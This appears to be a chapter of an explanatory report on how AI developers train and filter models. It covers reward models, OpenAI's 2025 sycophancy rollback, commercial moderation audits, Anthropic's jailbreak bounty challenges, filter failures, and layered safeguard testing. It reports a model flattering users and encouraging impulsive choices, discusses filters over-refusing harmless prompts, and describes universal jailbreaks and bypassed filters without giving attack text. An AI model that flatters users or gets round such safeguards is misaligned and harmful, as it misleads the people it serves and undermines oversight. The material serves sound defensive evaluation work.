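A filter can only block an answer or let it through, so the developer has to change the model to get better answers. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from large amounts of text and trains it to imitate good responses written by people or other models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well.

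Many of these scores go back to human comparisons. Suppose the model writes two answers to the question about the dog. Answer A declines to name a poison and suggests talking to the neighbour or complaining to the local council. Answer B just says that it can't help. A rater picks A. The developer collects many such choices and uses them to build a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a numerical score, *r*. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

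P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If both answers have the same score, the formula gives 50%. It gives 73% if A scores one point higher and 95% if A scores three points higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the percentages.

The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty of −ln(P), where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A and the reward model scored A one point higher than B, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scored A one point lower, the penalty is about 1.31, and the adjustment is larger.

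If six out of ten raters prefer A, the formula's best fit puts A only about 0.4 points ahead, so training pushes the model gently towards A. The reward model keeps no record of why the other four disagreed, so it can't distinguish careless raters from, say, the only doctors in the group.

The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If nothing held the model back, it might find odd answers that score well without being good, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting point:

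training score = r(A) − β × ln(p_new(A) / p_start(A))

The two p's are the probabilities of the answer under the new model and the starting model, and the developer chooses β, which sets how strongly training discourages change. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points. Peng and colleagues describe training from human feedback as a common way to make models safer, citing 2022 papers led by Long Ouyang of OpenAI and Yuntao Bai of Anthropic, but note that models trained this way remain open to jailbreaks.

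The reward model lets a limited number of human judgments influence answers to millions of prompts that no rater has seen. But it predicts which answer a rater would choose, and that is the best answer only if the raters choose well. The quality of its predictions as a guide therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what they look for.

### When clinicians do the rating

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's main model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had contributed. Some wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health, some analysed or rated the model's answers, and some advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad model behaviour in these conversations.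 Outside experts reviewed the guides, and OpenAI used them to train the model and measure the results.

The update dealt with suicide and self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI measured the change in several ways.

| Kind of conversation | Clinicians' ratings: undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: answers that followed the guides, old GPT-5 → new GPT-5 | OpenAI's estimate for real traffic: answers that fell short of the guides |
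|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% | about 80% fewer |

Every figure points to a real improvement, but the clinicians found a smaller one than the automated test measured. In the conversations about psychosis and mania, the share of answers that failed the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The clinicians found a drop of 39%. The two drops aren't strictly comparable, because the clinicians used GPT-4o as the baseline while the automated test used the earlier GPT-5. Part of the gap may also come from the guides, since a model that has learned from a set of guides should do well on a test that applies the same guides, even where a doctor would find fault with the answer.

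The clinicians' ratings are therefore the better evidence, though the clinicians quite often disagreed about individual answers. The clinicians also weren't wholly separate from the training. OpenAI says each of them did one or more of the tasks, so some who rated the new model may have written answers it learned from.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the clinicians. OpenAI didn't test the model with and without their contributions, and it also moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added links to crisis lines. The estimates for real traffic are especially uncertain because the conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and warned that small differences in measurement could noticeably change such figures.

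### When users do the rating

Six months earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. The model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This is a safety risk because many people consult the service about personal problems.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the fault to several changes that had each looked good alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The company called this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the clicks,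 so their contribution is likely but unproven.

A made-up example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer one point more than a flattering one, while the signal from users' clicks gives the flattering answer three points more. If the developer multiplies the click signal by 0.25 before adding it to the main one, the flattering answer gains only 0.75 points and the frank answer still wins. With the same signals and a multiplier of 0.5, the flattering answer gains 1.5 points and wins.

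OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. Its automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the new version. This test had much the same weakness as the training, because both counted approval from the person being flattered. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI put the positive numbers ahead of their doubts and later called this decision "the wrong call".

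OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use, including user feedback, had shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped to cause the problem as well as reveal it. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that it would in future block a launch over behaviour problems, even if the metrics looked good.

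The clinicians judged whether an answer was good for somebody else, against a professional standard, while a user's click shows whether the answer pleased that person at that moment. Clicks are good for finding unhelpful refusals and plain mistakes, because the person asking usually notices them. They're much less reliable when a good answer is unwelcome, as it often is to someone who is angry, deluded or asking for something dangerous (the shopper who wants to poison the dog would presumably give a refusal a thumbs-down).

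### Contractors who read real chats

Paid raters can correct for some of this because they have no personal stake in the answer. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, on the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and to rate and criticise its replies. Leaked documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to stop presenting itself as human and to be less sycophantic. Users' clicks had probably contributed to the sycophancy.

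These contractors assess the answer rather than the user, unlike the reviewers of flagged accounts, so their ratings can affect how the model responds to everyone.

Human review of chats reduces users' privacy. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read a chat, but the company acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

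### What can a provider learn from business traffic?

Prompts from the hardware chain's shoppers shouldn't turn up in Project Lily, because Microsoft doesn't pass them to OpenAI. Microsoft also promises not to use customers' prompts and answers to train foundation models, the large general models behind these services, or to improve any product without the customer's permission. For other developers' models that it hosts on what it calls serverless deployments, Microsoft similarly says it doesn't use the text to train or improve its own models, the developer's or anyone else's. These promises appear to cover the filters too, since improving a filter means improving a product.

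Google is more explicit about text it logs to look for abuse. Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring page, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, states that Google won't use this text to train or fine-tune "any AI/ML models". Read literally, that includes the classifier that flagged the text. Google Cloud also has a general rule against training on customers' data without their permission or instruction.

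Anthropic's rules for consumers are quite different, and are separate from its rules for commercial products. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that the company could use flagged conversations to improve its abuse detection but not its models. A later version of the privacy policy, recorded by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, permits Anthropic to use flagged conversations for "model improvement" even if the user has opted out of training. The stated purposes are to detect harmful content, enforce Anthropic's policies and conduct safety research. A harmful prompt may therefore help to train the next filter if someone types it into a personal Claude account, but may not if they type it into a shop's assistant on Google Cloud.

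A provider that never trains on its customers' traffic has to guess what that traffic looks like, and its filter could be considerably worse as a result. Markov and colleagues trained one version of their filter on public and artificial examples, and another on the same examples plus 60,000 labelled pieces of real traffic. The score for detecting self-harm rose from 0.086 to 0.621, where 1 is perfect, and scores in the other seven categories improved too. Some of the gain may have come from having more data, and today's language models can write far more realistic artificial examples than the models of 2022 could.

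Some lessons can still get through:

- **With permission.** A customer can agree to let the provider use its data. It can also keep the benefit to itself, since Microsoft lets customers save their prompts and answers and use them to test or fine-tune their own models. Nobody else can use the resulting model, so other customers learn nothing from it.
- **As statistics.** The anonymised classifier statistics that AWS mentioned in April could show developers that a kind of abuse is increasing, but not the wording that a filter needs to recognise.
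- **Through reports.** A customer or researcher can send in an example of what went wrong. This works only for problems that somebody notices.
- **From other sources.** Developers can learn from their own consumer services and from red teaming. Both may miss what is particular to business use, such as long documents or agents that work inside a company's systems.

Reviewers may also pass on what they remember. An employee who has read a new attack could suggest a rule against it, or write an example that copies none of the customer's words. The method that Peng and colleagues tested would need only one such example. Microsoft and Google don't say whether their promises allow this. A strict reading might forbid it, because the lesson still comes from a customer's prompt, but it would be odd to expect an employee to forget an attack that could soon affect another customer.

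For now, the hardware chain can probably fix its own assistant faster than it can get Microsoft to fix the shared filter. It can save its traffic, have staff mark the filter's mistakes, change the level at which it blocks violent content, and send Microsoft the worst examples. All of this depends on keeping records, so a customer that protects privacy by storing nothing also loses much of its own chance to learn.

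## How well do the automatic filters work in controlled tests?

The hardware chain can test Microsoft's filter without seeing how it works, by sending it prompts and counting the mistakes. Researchers have done this with the main commercial filters, using thousands of texts per test. The filters did best on openly hateful or dangerous text in English, and worse on veiled insults, languages their makers hadn't trained them for, and harms outside their categories. The same filter can do well in one test and poorly in another, so it matters how each test works.

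### Four ways to test a filter

Most tests use a fixed set of prompts that people or other AI models have labelled as harmful or harmless. The tester runs the filter on the set and compares its decisions with the labels. The test is easy to repeat and can be used on many filters. But it doesn't measure how well a filter holds up when a determined person rewords a blocked request. In many sets, about half the prompts are harmful, a much larger share than in real traffic, so precision looks much better than it would in real use.

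To measure over-refusal, a tester needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A good match for the question about the neighbour's dog would be "My dog has eaten rat poison. What should I do?", because a filter that only looks for the words "dog" and "poison" will wrongly flag it. Easy prompts are a much weaker test. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives false-alarm rates of only 0.01% and 0.04% for a filter checking two models' answers, but the questions were mostly about maths, coding, science and everyday tasks.

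In red teaming, people try to get past the filter, often for a prize. If someone succeeds, the filter clearly has a real weakness. If nobody does, the testers may just have needed more time or a bigger reward.

The last method is a trial run in which the filter scores real users' prompts without blocking any. This gives the best estimate of how often the filter would interrupt ordinary users. It can't measure recall, because nobody has labelled the harmful prompts that the filter missed.

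### An audit of five moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial services that detect hate speech. These were services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, plus Perspective from Jigsaw, which belongs to Google's parent company. They used four public collections of text, each balanced between hateful and harmless examples. The table shows the results for two of these collections, one with mostly open hate and one that concentrates on stereotypes and insinuation.

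| Service | Open hate: harmless text flagged | Open hate: hateful text missed | Implied hate: harmless text flagged | Implied hate: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

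All five services missed more hate when it was implied than when it was open. Google missed very little open hate but flagged more than half of the harmless comments.

Amazon did best on open hate, where about 92% of the comments it flagged were hateful. With the same error rates, that share would fall to about 11% if only one comment in 100 were hateful.

The services made more mistakes with text about some groups than others. In one partly computer-generated dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. The services tended to wrongly flag harmless text about Black, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hate. They also often missed implied hate against LGBTQIA+ and disabled people.

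To find out why, Hartmann and colleagues took thousands of sentences and changed only the group named, for example from a majority to a minority. Most minority terms raised the hate score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms, which raised the score in every service, and weak or absent for terms for Latino and Asian people. This is better evidence of bias than the error rates alone, because the rest of the sentence stayed the same. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased, perhaps partly because OpenAI had already found this kind of fault in its own filter and trained against it.

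The audit, which ran from March to August 2024, tested general moderation tools, several of which differ from the filters now used with hosted models. Microsoft's current filter, for example, is a different product, Azure AI Content Safety. But newer filters may share the weakness of reacting to particular words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three of them with a list of banned sexual words. Two of the filters had an agreement score of about 0.5 with the list and the third about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are a reason to check whether the filters react to single words, but they don't prove it, since sexual content naturally contains sexual words.

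### Newer tests of Azure, Bedrock and Google

Several newer tests report an F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A perfect filter scores 100. A filter with 40% precision and 80% recall scores 53. The score is closer to the lower of the two, so a filter can't score well by flagging only a few obvious cases.

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters against rules taken from more than 150 policy documents on subjects such as social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. They used language models to write examples that broke each rule, plus safe versions on the same topic. Microsoft's Azure filter caught at most 13% of the violations in any group of rules, and none in finance. Amazon's Bedrock filter caught between 27% and 80%, depending on the group.

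Azure's zero in finance is to be expected, because Microsoft built its main filter to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, not insider trading. Its 11–13% on social media rules is harder to excuse, because some of those rules cover child sexual exploitation and terrorism. The research team included people from Virtue AI, an AI security company, but most worked at universities.

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite ranking. They tested filters on 1,341 texts in Singlish (an English-based language widely spoken in Singapore) and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Azure's average F1 score was 66 and Bedrock's was 22.

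The next table shows these results alongside those from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which compared English with seven Southeast Asian languages. The paper used the same kind of score as OpenAI's 2022 filter study, but out of 100. Scores in different columns aren't comparable.

| Filter | Kang and colleagues: recall, lowest to highest | Tasawong and colleagues: English → Southeast Asian languages | Chua and colleagues: average F1 in four languages |
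|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0–13% | 80.0 → 74.5 | 66.2 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 27–80% | Not tested | 21.5 |
| Google Model Armor | Not tested | 79.1 → 72.5 | 69.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0–47% | 88.0 → 78.3 | 51.1 |

The last column is a poor basis for choosing a supplier. About 77% of the texts in that test were harmful, so a program that flagged everything would score about 87, which is higher than the average of any of the 13 filters tested. Such a program would be useless in a shop. The test therefore shows fairly well which filters miss harmful text, but provides little information about over-blocking.

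It also put some filters at a disadvantage. Roughly a fifth of the texts came from an automated search for mistakes made by five filters, including those of Azure, Bedrock and OpenAI. Google's filter wasn't among the five, which may have helped it get the best average of the commercial services.

### How much does language matter?

Microsoft trained and tested its four main text filters in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the service can work in many other languages but that "the quality might vary", and it tells customers to do their own testing.

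The test by Chua and colleagues supports this warning. Azure scored 74 in Chinese, which is on Microsoft's list, and averaged about 64 in Singlish, Malay and Tamil. Bedrock scored 66.5 in Singlish and 18.5 in Malay, but only 0.6 in both Chinese and Tamil, so it must have missed nearly all of the harmful text in those two languages, at least with the default settings that the team used.

Tasawong and colleagues give a cleaner comparison for the other services. They took 600 prompts from English test sets, translated them by machine into seven Southeast Asian languages and had fluent speakers correct the translations. Because the prompts have the same content in each language, a lower score is probably due to the language. Scores fell by an average of 5.7 points across all the filters, which performed worst in Tamil and Burmese. None of the seven languages is on Microsoft's list.

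Filters can miss harmful prompts even in languages they handle well. The researchers also tested prompts asking for material that encouraged people to break local customs or taboos. Scores on these were about 36 points lower, even when the prompts were in English. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted prompts that were merely "sensitive" as safe, and this type of score tends to fall when a smaller share of the prompts is harmful. But a filter is also unlikely to detect a request for help breaking a taboo if it has no information about that taboo.

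Unfamiliar language can also cause false positives. Chua and colleagues cite "jump down MRT track", a common Singaporean expression of frustration that refers to the metro. Most of the filters treated it as a serious risk of self-harm.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can hide these problems. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several filters looked accurate partly because they flagged very little outside English, which made most of their flags correct but left them with poor recall. Scores also depend heavily on the test. One version of Qwen3Guard, a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 84 on one multilingual test set and 52 on another.

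Training a filter on the languages it will screen seems to help. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports a gap of only about one F1 point between English and ten Indian languages for a filter trained on all eleven. The filter's developers ran this test themselves.

Singapore's government uses a small filter built for local conditions. Tan, Chua and colleagues found that it beat several commercial services across 17 test sets (*LionGuard 2*, 2025). They also built the filter, so the separate test by Tasawong and colleagues is a useful check. The filter scored 72.7 in Southeast Asian languages in that test, about level with Google and below Azure and OpenAI. It wasn't designed for most of those languages, so the two results are compatible. Local training probably helps most with the languages it covers.

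Many languages have little data for testing filters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes hate-speech test sets built by native speakers in ten languages, and another collection covering fifteen African languages. These sets still don't cover messages that mix two languages. According to *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, high scores in English don't carry over to languages with little training data.

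### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, a narrower kind of filter that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It built these classifiers from written rules, and later built Fable 5's biology filter the same way.

For their first test in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They sent in 113 reports, but no report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

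This prototype wasn't fit for everyday use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. A filter that refuses that much should be hard to get past.

The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the work, describes a test of this version with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The filter reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, against a model that had already been through refusal training. The researchers had removed prompts that failed against a model with no refusal training, so the 86% isn't the success rate of a typical attack.

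In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Users with harmless chemistry questions were affected by refusals more than the average suggests. A filter built with the same methods to cover the full range of weapons refused about 1.7% of traffic, so the small increase depended partly on the first filter's narrow subject. The first filter also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

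In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its filters designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline.

The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated persistent attackers and updated the filter.

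Counting only universal jailbreaks may make a filter look stronger than it is. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argued that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The prototype's results partly support him, since nine reports described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic would reply that making such a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs reliable answers about most of them. That is a fair argument about novices, but an expert who lacks one piece of information might need only one answer.

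Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A check that uses very little computing monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fuller check, which looks at the answer together with the question. The new filter needs about 3.5% of the computing that the older design required. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, testers found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight.

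The new filter showed one weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The new filter is probably better, but a rate based on one weakness is very uncertain. If it had been no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about four weaknesses on average. There would still have been about a 12% chance of finding no more than one, assuming the attempts were independent.

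The prize programme's results may also understate what stronger attackers could do. Participants found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the filter, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

To measure over-refusal, Cunningham and colleagues ran the new filter on real traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the older design flagged only 0.073% when they measured it again, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from something other than the new design. The 0.05% rate is still very low for a filter that resisted so many attempts, and the share of harmless queries it would block could be even lower, since some of the flags may have been correct.

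### Why scores fall in real use

**Test prompts can leak into training.** Many test sets are public, so a developer can train a filter on them, perhaps without realising it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available filters on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall score got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. Another filter's accuracy was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

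Leaked prompts are one explanation, but the new prompts may also have been harder, since Young wrote many of them to look like ordinary research or business requests. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a detector got a perfect F1 score on a set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 unseen prompts. The zero might also mean that the second set tested something the detector wasn't built to find. To separate these explanations, a tester would need new prompts as difficult as the old ones.

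Some tests may be too easy. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that a small filter matched a much larger one that reasons step by step before deciding. Either the reasoning doesn't help, or the test sets contain too few cases that need it.

**Attackers can try repeatedly and adapt their prompts.** If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 16 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance may be lower for someone who repeats the same failed prompt and higher for someone who learns from each refusal.

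**Customers use different thresholds.** A published score usually describes a filter at one setting, often 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tasawong and colleagues found that two filters had their best F1 scores at a threshold of about 0.1, so testing them at the usual setting understated how well they could perform. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 75% of the hate in one collection but wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless text, so a lower threshold might have suited it better. If the hardware chain sets its filter to block only high-level violence, it can't learn from a test at the medium setting how many violent prompts will get through.

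**Labels depend on someone's policy.** Hartmann and colleagues reviewed a sample of the services' apparent mistakes and disagreed with some of the labels. They judged that 7–12% of the "missed" hate, depending on the service, wasn't hateful. Human labellers also disagree with one another, especially about politics and culture.

Two AI models can apply the same written policy differently. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) describes a test in which Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same instructions for checking answers to biology questions. Of the 1,664 answers on which both gave a valid decision, Gemini allowed 508 that Claude refused, partly removed or marked with a warning. The test doesn't show which model was right, but a customer who switched from one to the other would get a very different filter with the same policy.

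## Do several layers protect better than one?

Several layers usually protect better than one, but how much better depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. To get a harmful answer, the question about poisoning the neighbour's dog must get past an input filter, a model trained to refuse and an output filter. Each can fail, so services use all three in the hope that one will stop what another lets through.

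### When two filters miss the same prompt

The chance that a harmful prompt gets past two filters is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose a service with two filters receives 1,000 harmful prompts. On its own, the first filter would miss 200 (20%) and the second would miss 100 (10%). If their mistakes are unrelated, the second filter misses 10% of the 200 prompts that got past the first, so 20 prompts, or 2% of the total, get past both. But the 100 prompts that the second filter misses might all be among the 200 that the first misses. Then 100 prompts, or 10%, get past both, and the second filter alone would block just as many.

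Two filters trained on similar English examples will probably both miss a harmful prompt in Tamil. An input filter and an output filter may share fewer misses, because a disguised question can still produce a plainly dangerous answer. The combined miss rate can fall below 2% if the second filter is especially good at catching what the first one misses.

These percentages are averages over a fixed set of prompts. When an attacker keeps rewording a request, they matter less than how long it takes to find a version that gets past every layer.

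Adding a layer can also block more harmless prompts. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless prompts, together they block about 2% if their mistakes are unrelated and 1% if they make the same ones. Ordinary users are therefore better off when the filters' false positives overlap, although overlap in the harmful prompts they miss is bad for safety.

Sometimes one fault disables several layers at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flags, so nothing reached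 a reviewer, and review was almost certain to miss any dangerous prompt. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

### Why human review mostly corrects false positives

An output filter can catch a prompt that the input filter missed, because it checks the answer regardless of what the input filter decided. Human reviewers, however, usually read only what an automatic system has flagged.

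At its medium setting, the imaginary filter from the start checks 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 200. Suppose people read all 200 and correctly judge 90% of the harmful prompts and 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Filter alone | Filter, then human review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 80 | 72 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 20 | 28 |
| Harmless prompts treated as harmful | 120 | 12 |
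| Precision | 40% | 86% |
| Recall | 80% | 72% |

The reviewers remove 90% of the false positives, but they also dismiss eight harmful prompts that the filter had caught. Even perfect reviewers would leave recall at 80%, because they never see the 20 harmful prompts that the filter missed.

An automatic second check can have the same effect. Anthropic monitors the AI agents its staff use, and a second stage removes common false alarms before people review about 50 cases a week. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also lost most of the true positives.

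Anthropic's investigation of the contractor chats depended on a first check in much the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 searched everything the contractors had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though The Next Web mentions a handful of conversations that could have served harmful as well as legitimate research. This is decent evidence that the 62 flags were mostly false alarms, but if Sonnet 5 failed to flag a dangerous conversation, probably nobody read it.

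People can find false negatives when material reaches them by another route, such as pattern detection, which can pick out messages that looked harmless one at a time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report from a cybersecurity perspective, describes attacks through customers' stolen accounts or API keys (codes that let software connect to a service), several of which Anthropic caught only by looking across many requests over time. Deidre McPhillips reported for CNN that Anthropic also looked for biological misuse across 30 days of activity and found about 35 separate research efforts that were potentially concerning.

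Reading a random sample of unflagged traffic can also find what the filter missed. In the example above, 20 of the 9,800 unflagged prompts are harmful, so a person who read 500 of them would find about one. If harmful prompts were 100 times rarer, the person would have to read about 50,000 to find one. Random samples are useful for estimating how often a filter makes common mistakes, but they're a poor way to catch a rare and very dangerous user. They also require people to read a lot of innocent customers' text.

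Reports from outside don't depend on a filter. Anthropic takes them through a bug bounty, a form for security flaws and an email address for users. In April 2026 an outside tip led it to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They had access to models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which they could use without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic needed the tip to find the problem, but contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

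### How detection raises an attacker's costs

A layer that acts too late to stop one answer can still make the next one harder to get. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 4.4% chance of success, the rate from one of Anthropic's filter tests. An attacker needs about 23 attempts on average, which might take an hour. Suppose also that the service closes an account after five blocked attempts and that opening a new one takes two days. The attacker loses about four accounts on average before the first success, which adds about eight days. If opening a new account took five minutes, the bans would add only 20 minutes.

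Bans therefore work best together with identity checks, though people can evade both. Some of the users in McPhillips' report got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. The company responded by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Better filters can help even when a banned person returns, because an updated filter may block the old method for everyone.

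The hardware chain benefits less from this kind of layering, because Microsoft can't easily block an individual shopper, and a shopper who doesn't need to log in can come back immediately.

Human review may matter more for bans than for blocked prompts, because a wrongly blocked prompt is annoying but a wrongly closed account could stop a business from working. If the service in the table closed an account for every flag, it would ban 120 innocent users and 80 guilty ones. If reviewers checked the flags first, it would ban 12 innocent users and 72 guilty ones. Review can therefore justify a strong penalty that would be unfair if it followed automatically from a flag.

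### Testing the whole system

To find out how much protection the layers give together, somebody has to test them together or combine separate results in a sensible way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, proposed a procedure with five steps. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to:

1. **State the requirement.** A rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". The developer also says which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
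2. **List the safeguards.** System safeguards stop a person who has access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep that person out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as attacks change.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include red teaming, tests on fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. Outsiders should produce some of the evidence or check it.
4. **Plan regular retesting**, because new jailbreaks appear after launch.
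5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough**, and write down why. AISI would like outsiders to review this justification too.

The procedure can fit both a shopping assistant and a model that might help with weapons. It doesn't set a minimum standard, so a developer could follow every step and still accept weak protection. Its main benefit is that outsiders can see what the developer was trying to achieve and where the evidence falls short.

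Red teams can attack one safeguard or all of them at once. A combined test shows whether the same attack defeats several layers, but it may not show which layer is weak. Anthropic addressed this partly by giving government testers from the UK and US direct access to its filters' scores, so they could see how close an attack came to getting past the filters and refine it.

AISI staff also helped to develop a full example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer uses refusal training, filters, identity checks, bans, payments for reported jailbreaks and daily updates. People review only the most serious incidents,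 before the developer reports the user to the authorities.

Experts write a set of requests that an attacker might make. A red team tries to get the system to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each member gets for the time spent. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unprotected model's answer. The team faces the refusals and filters together, so the results include attacks that defeat both, and the developer doesn't have to assume that the layers fail independently.

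The developer measures bans separately, since constantly locking out the red team would waste its time. The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks to find out how large the penalty should be. One practical reason for splitting the work this way, according to UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, is that testing every safeguard at once is often too difficult.

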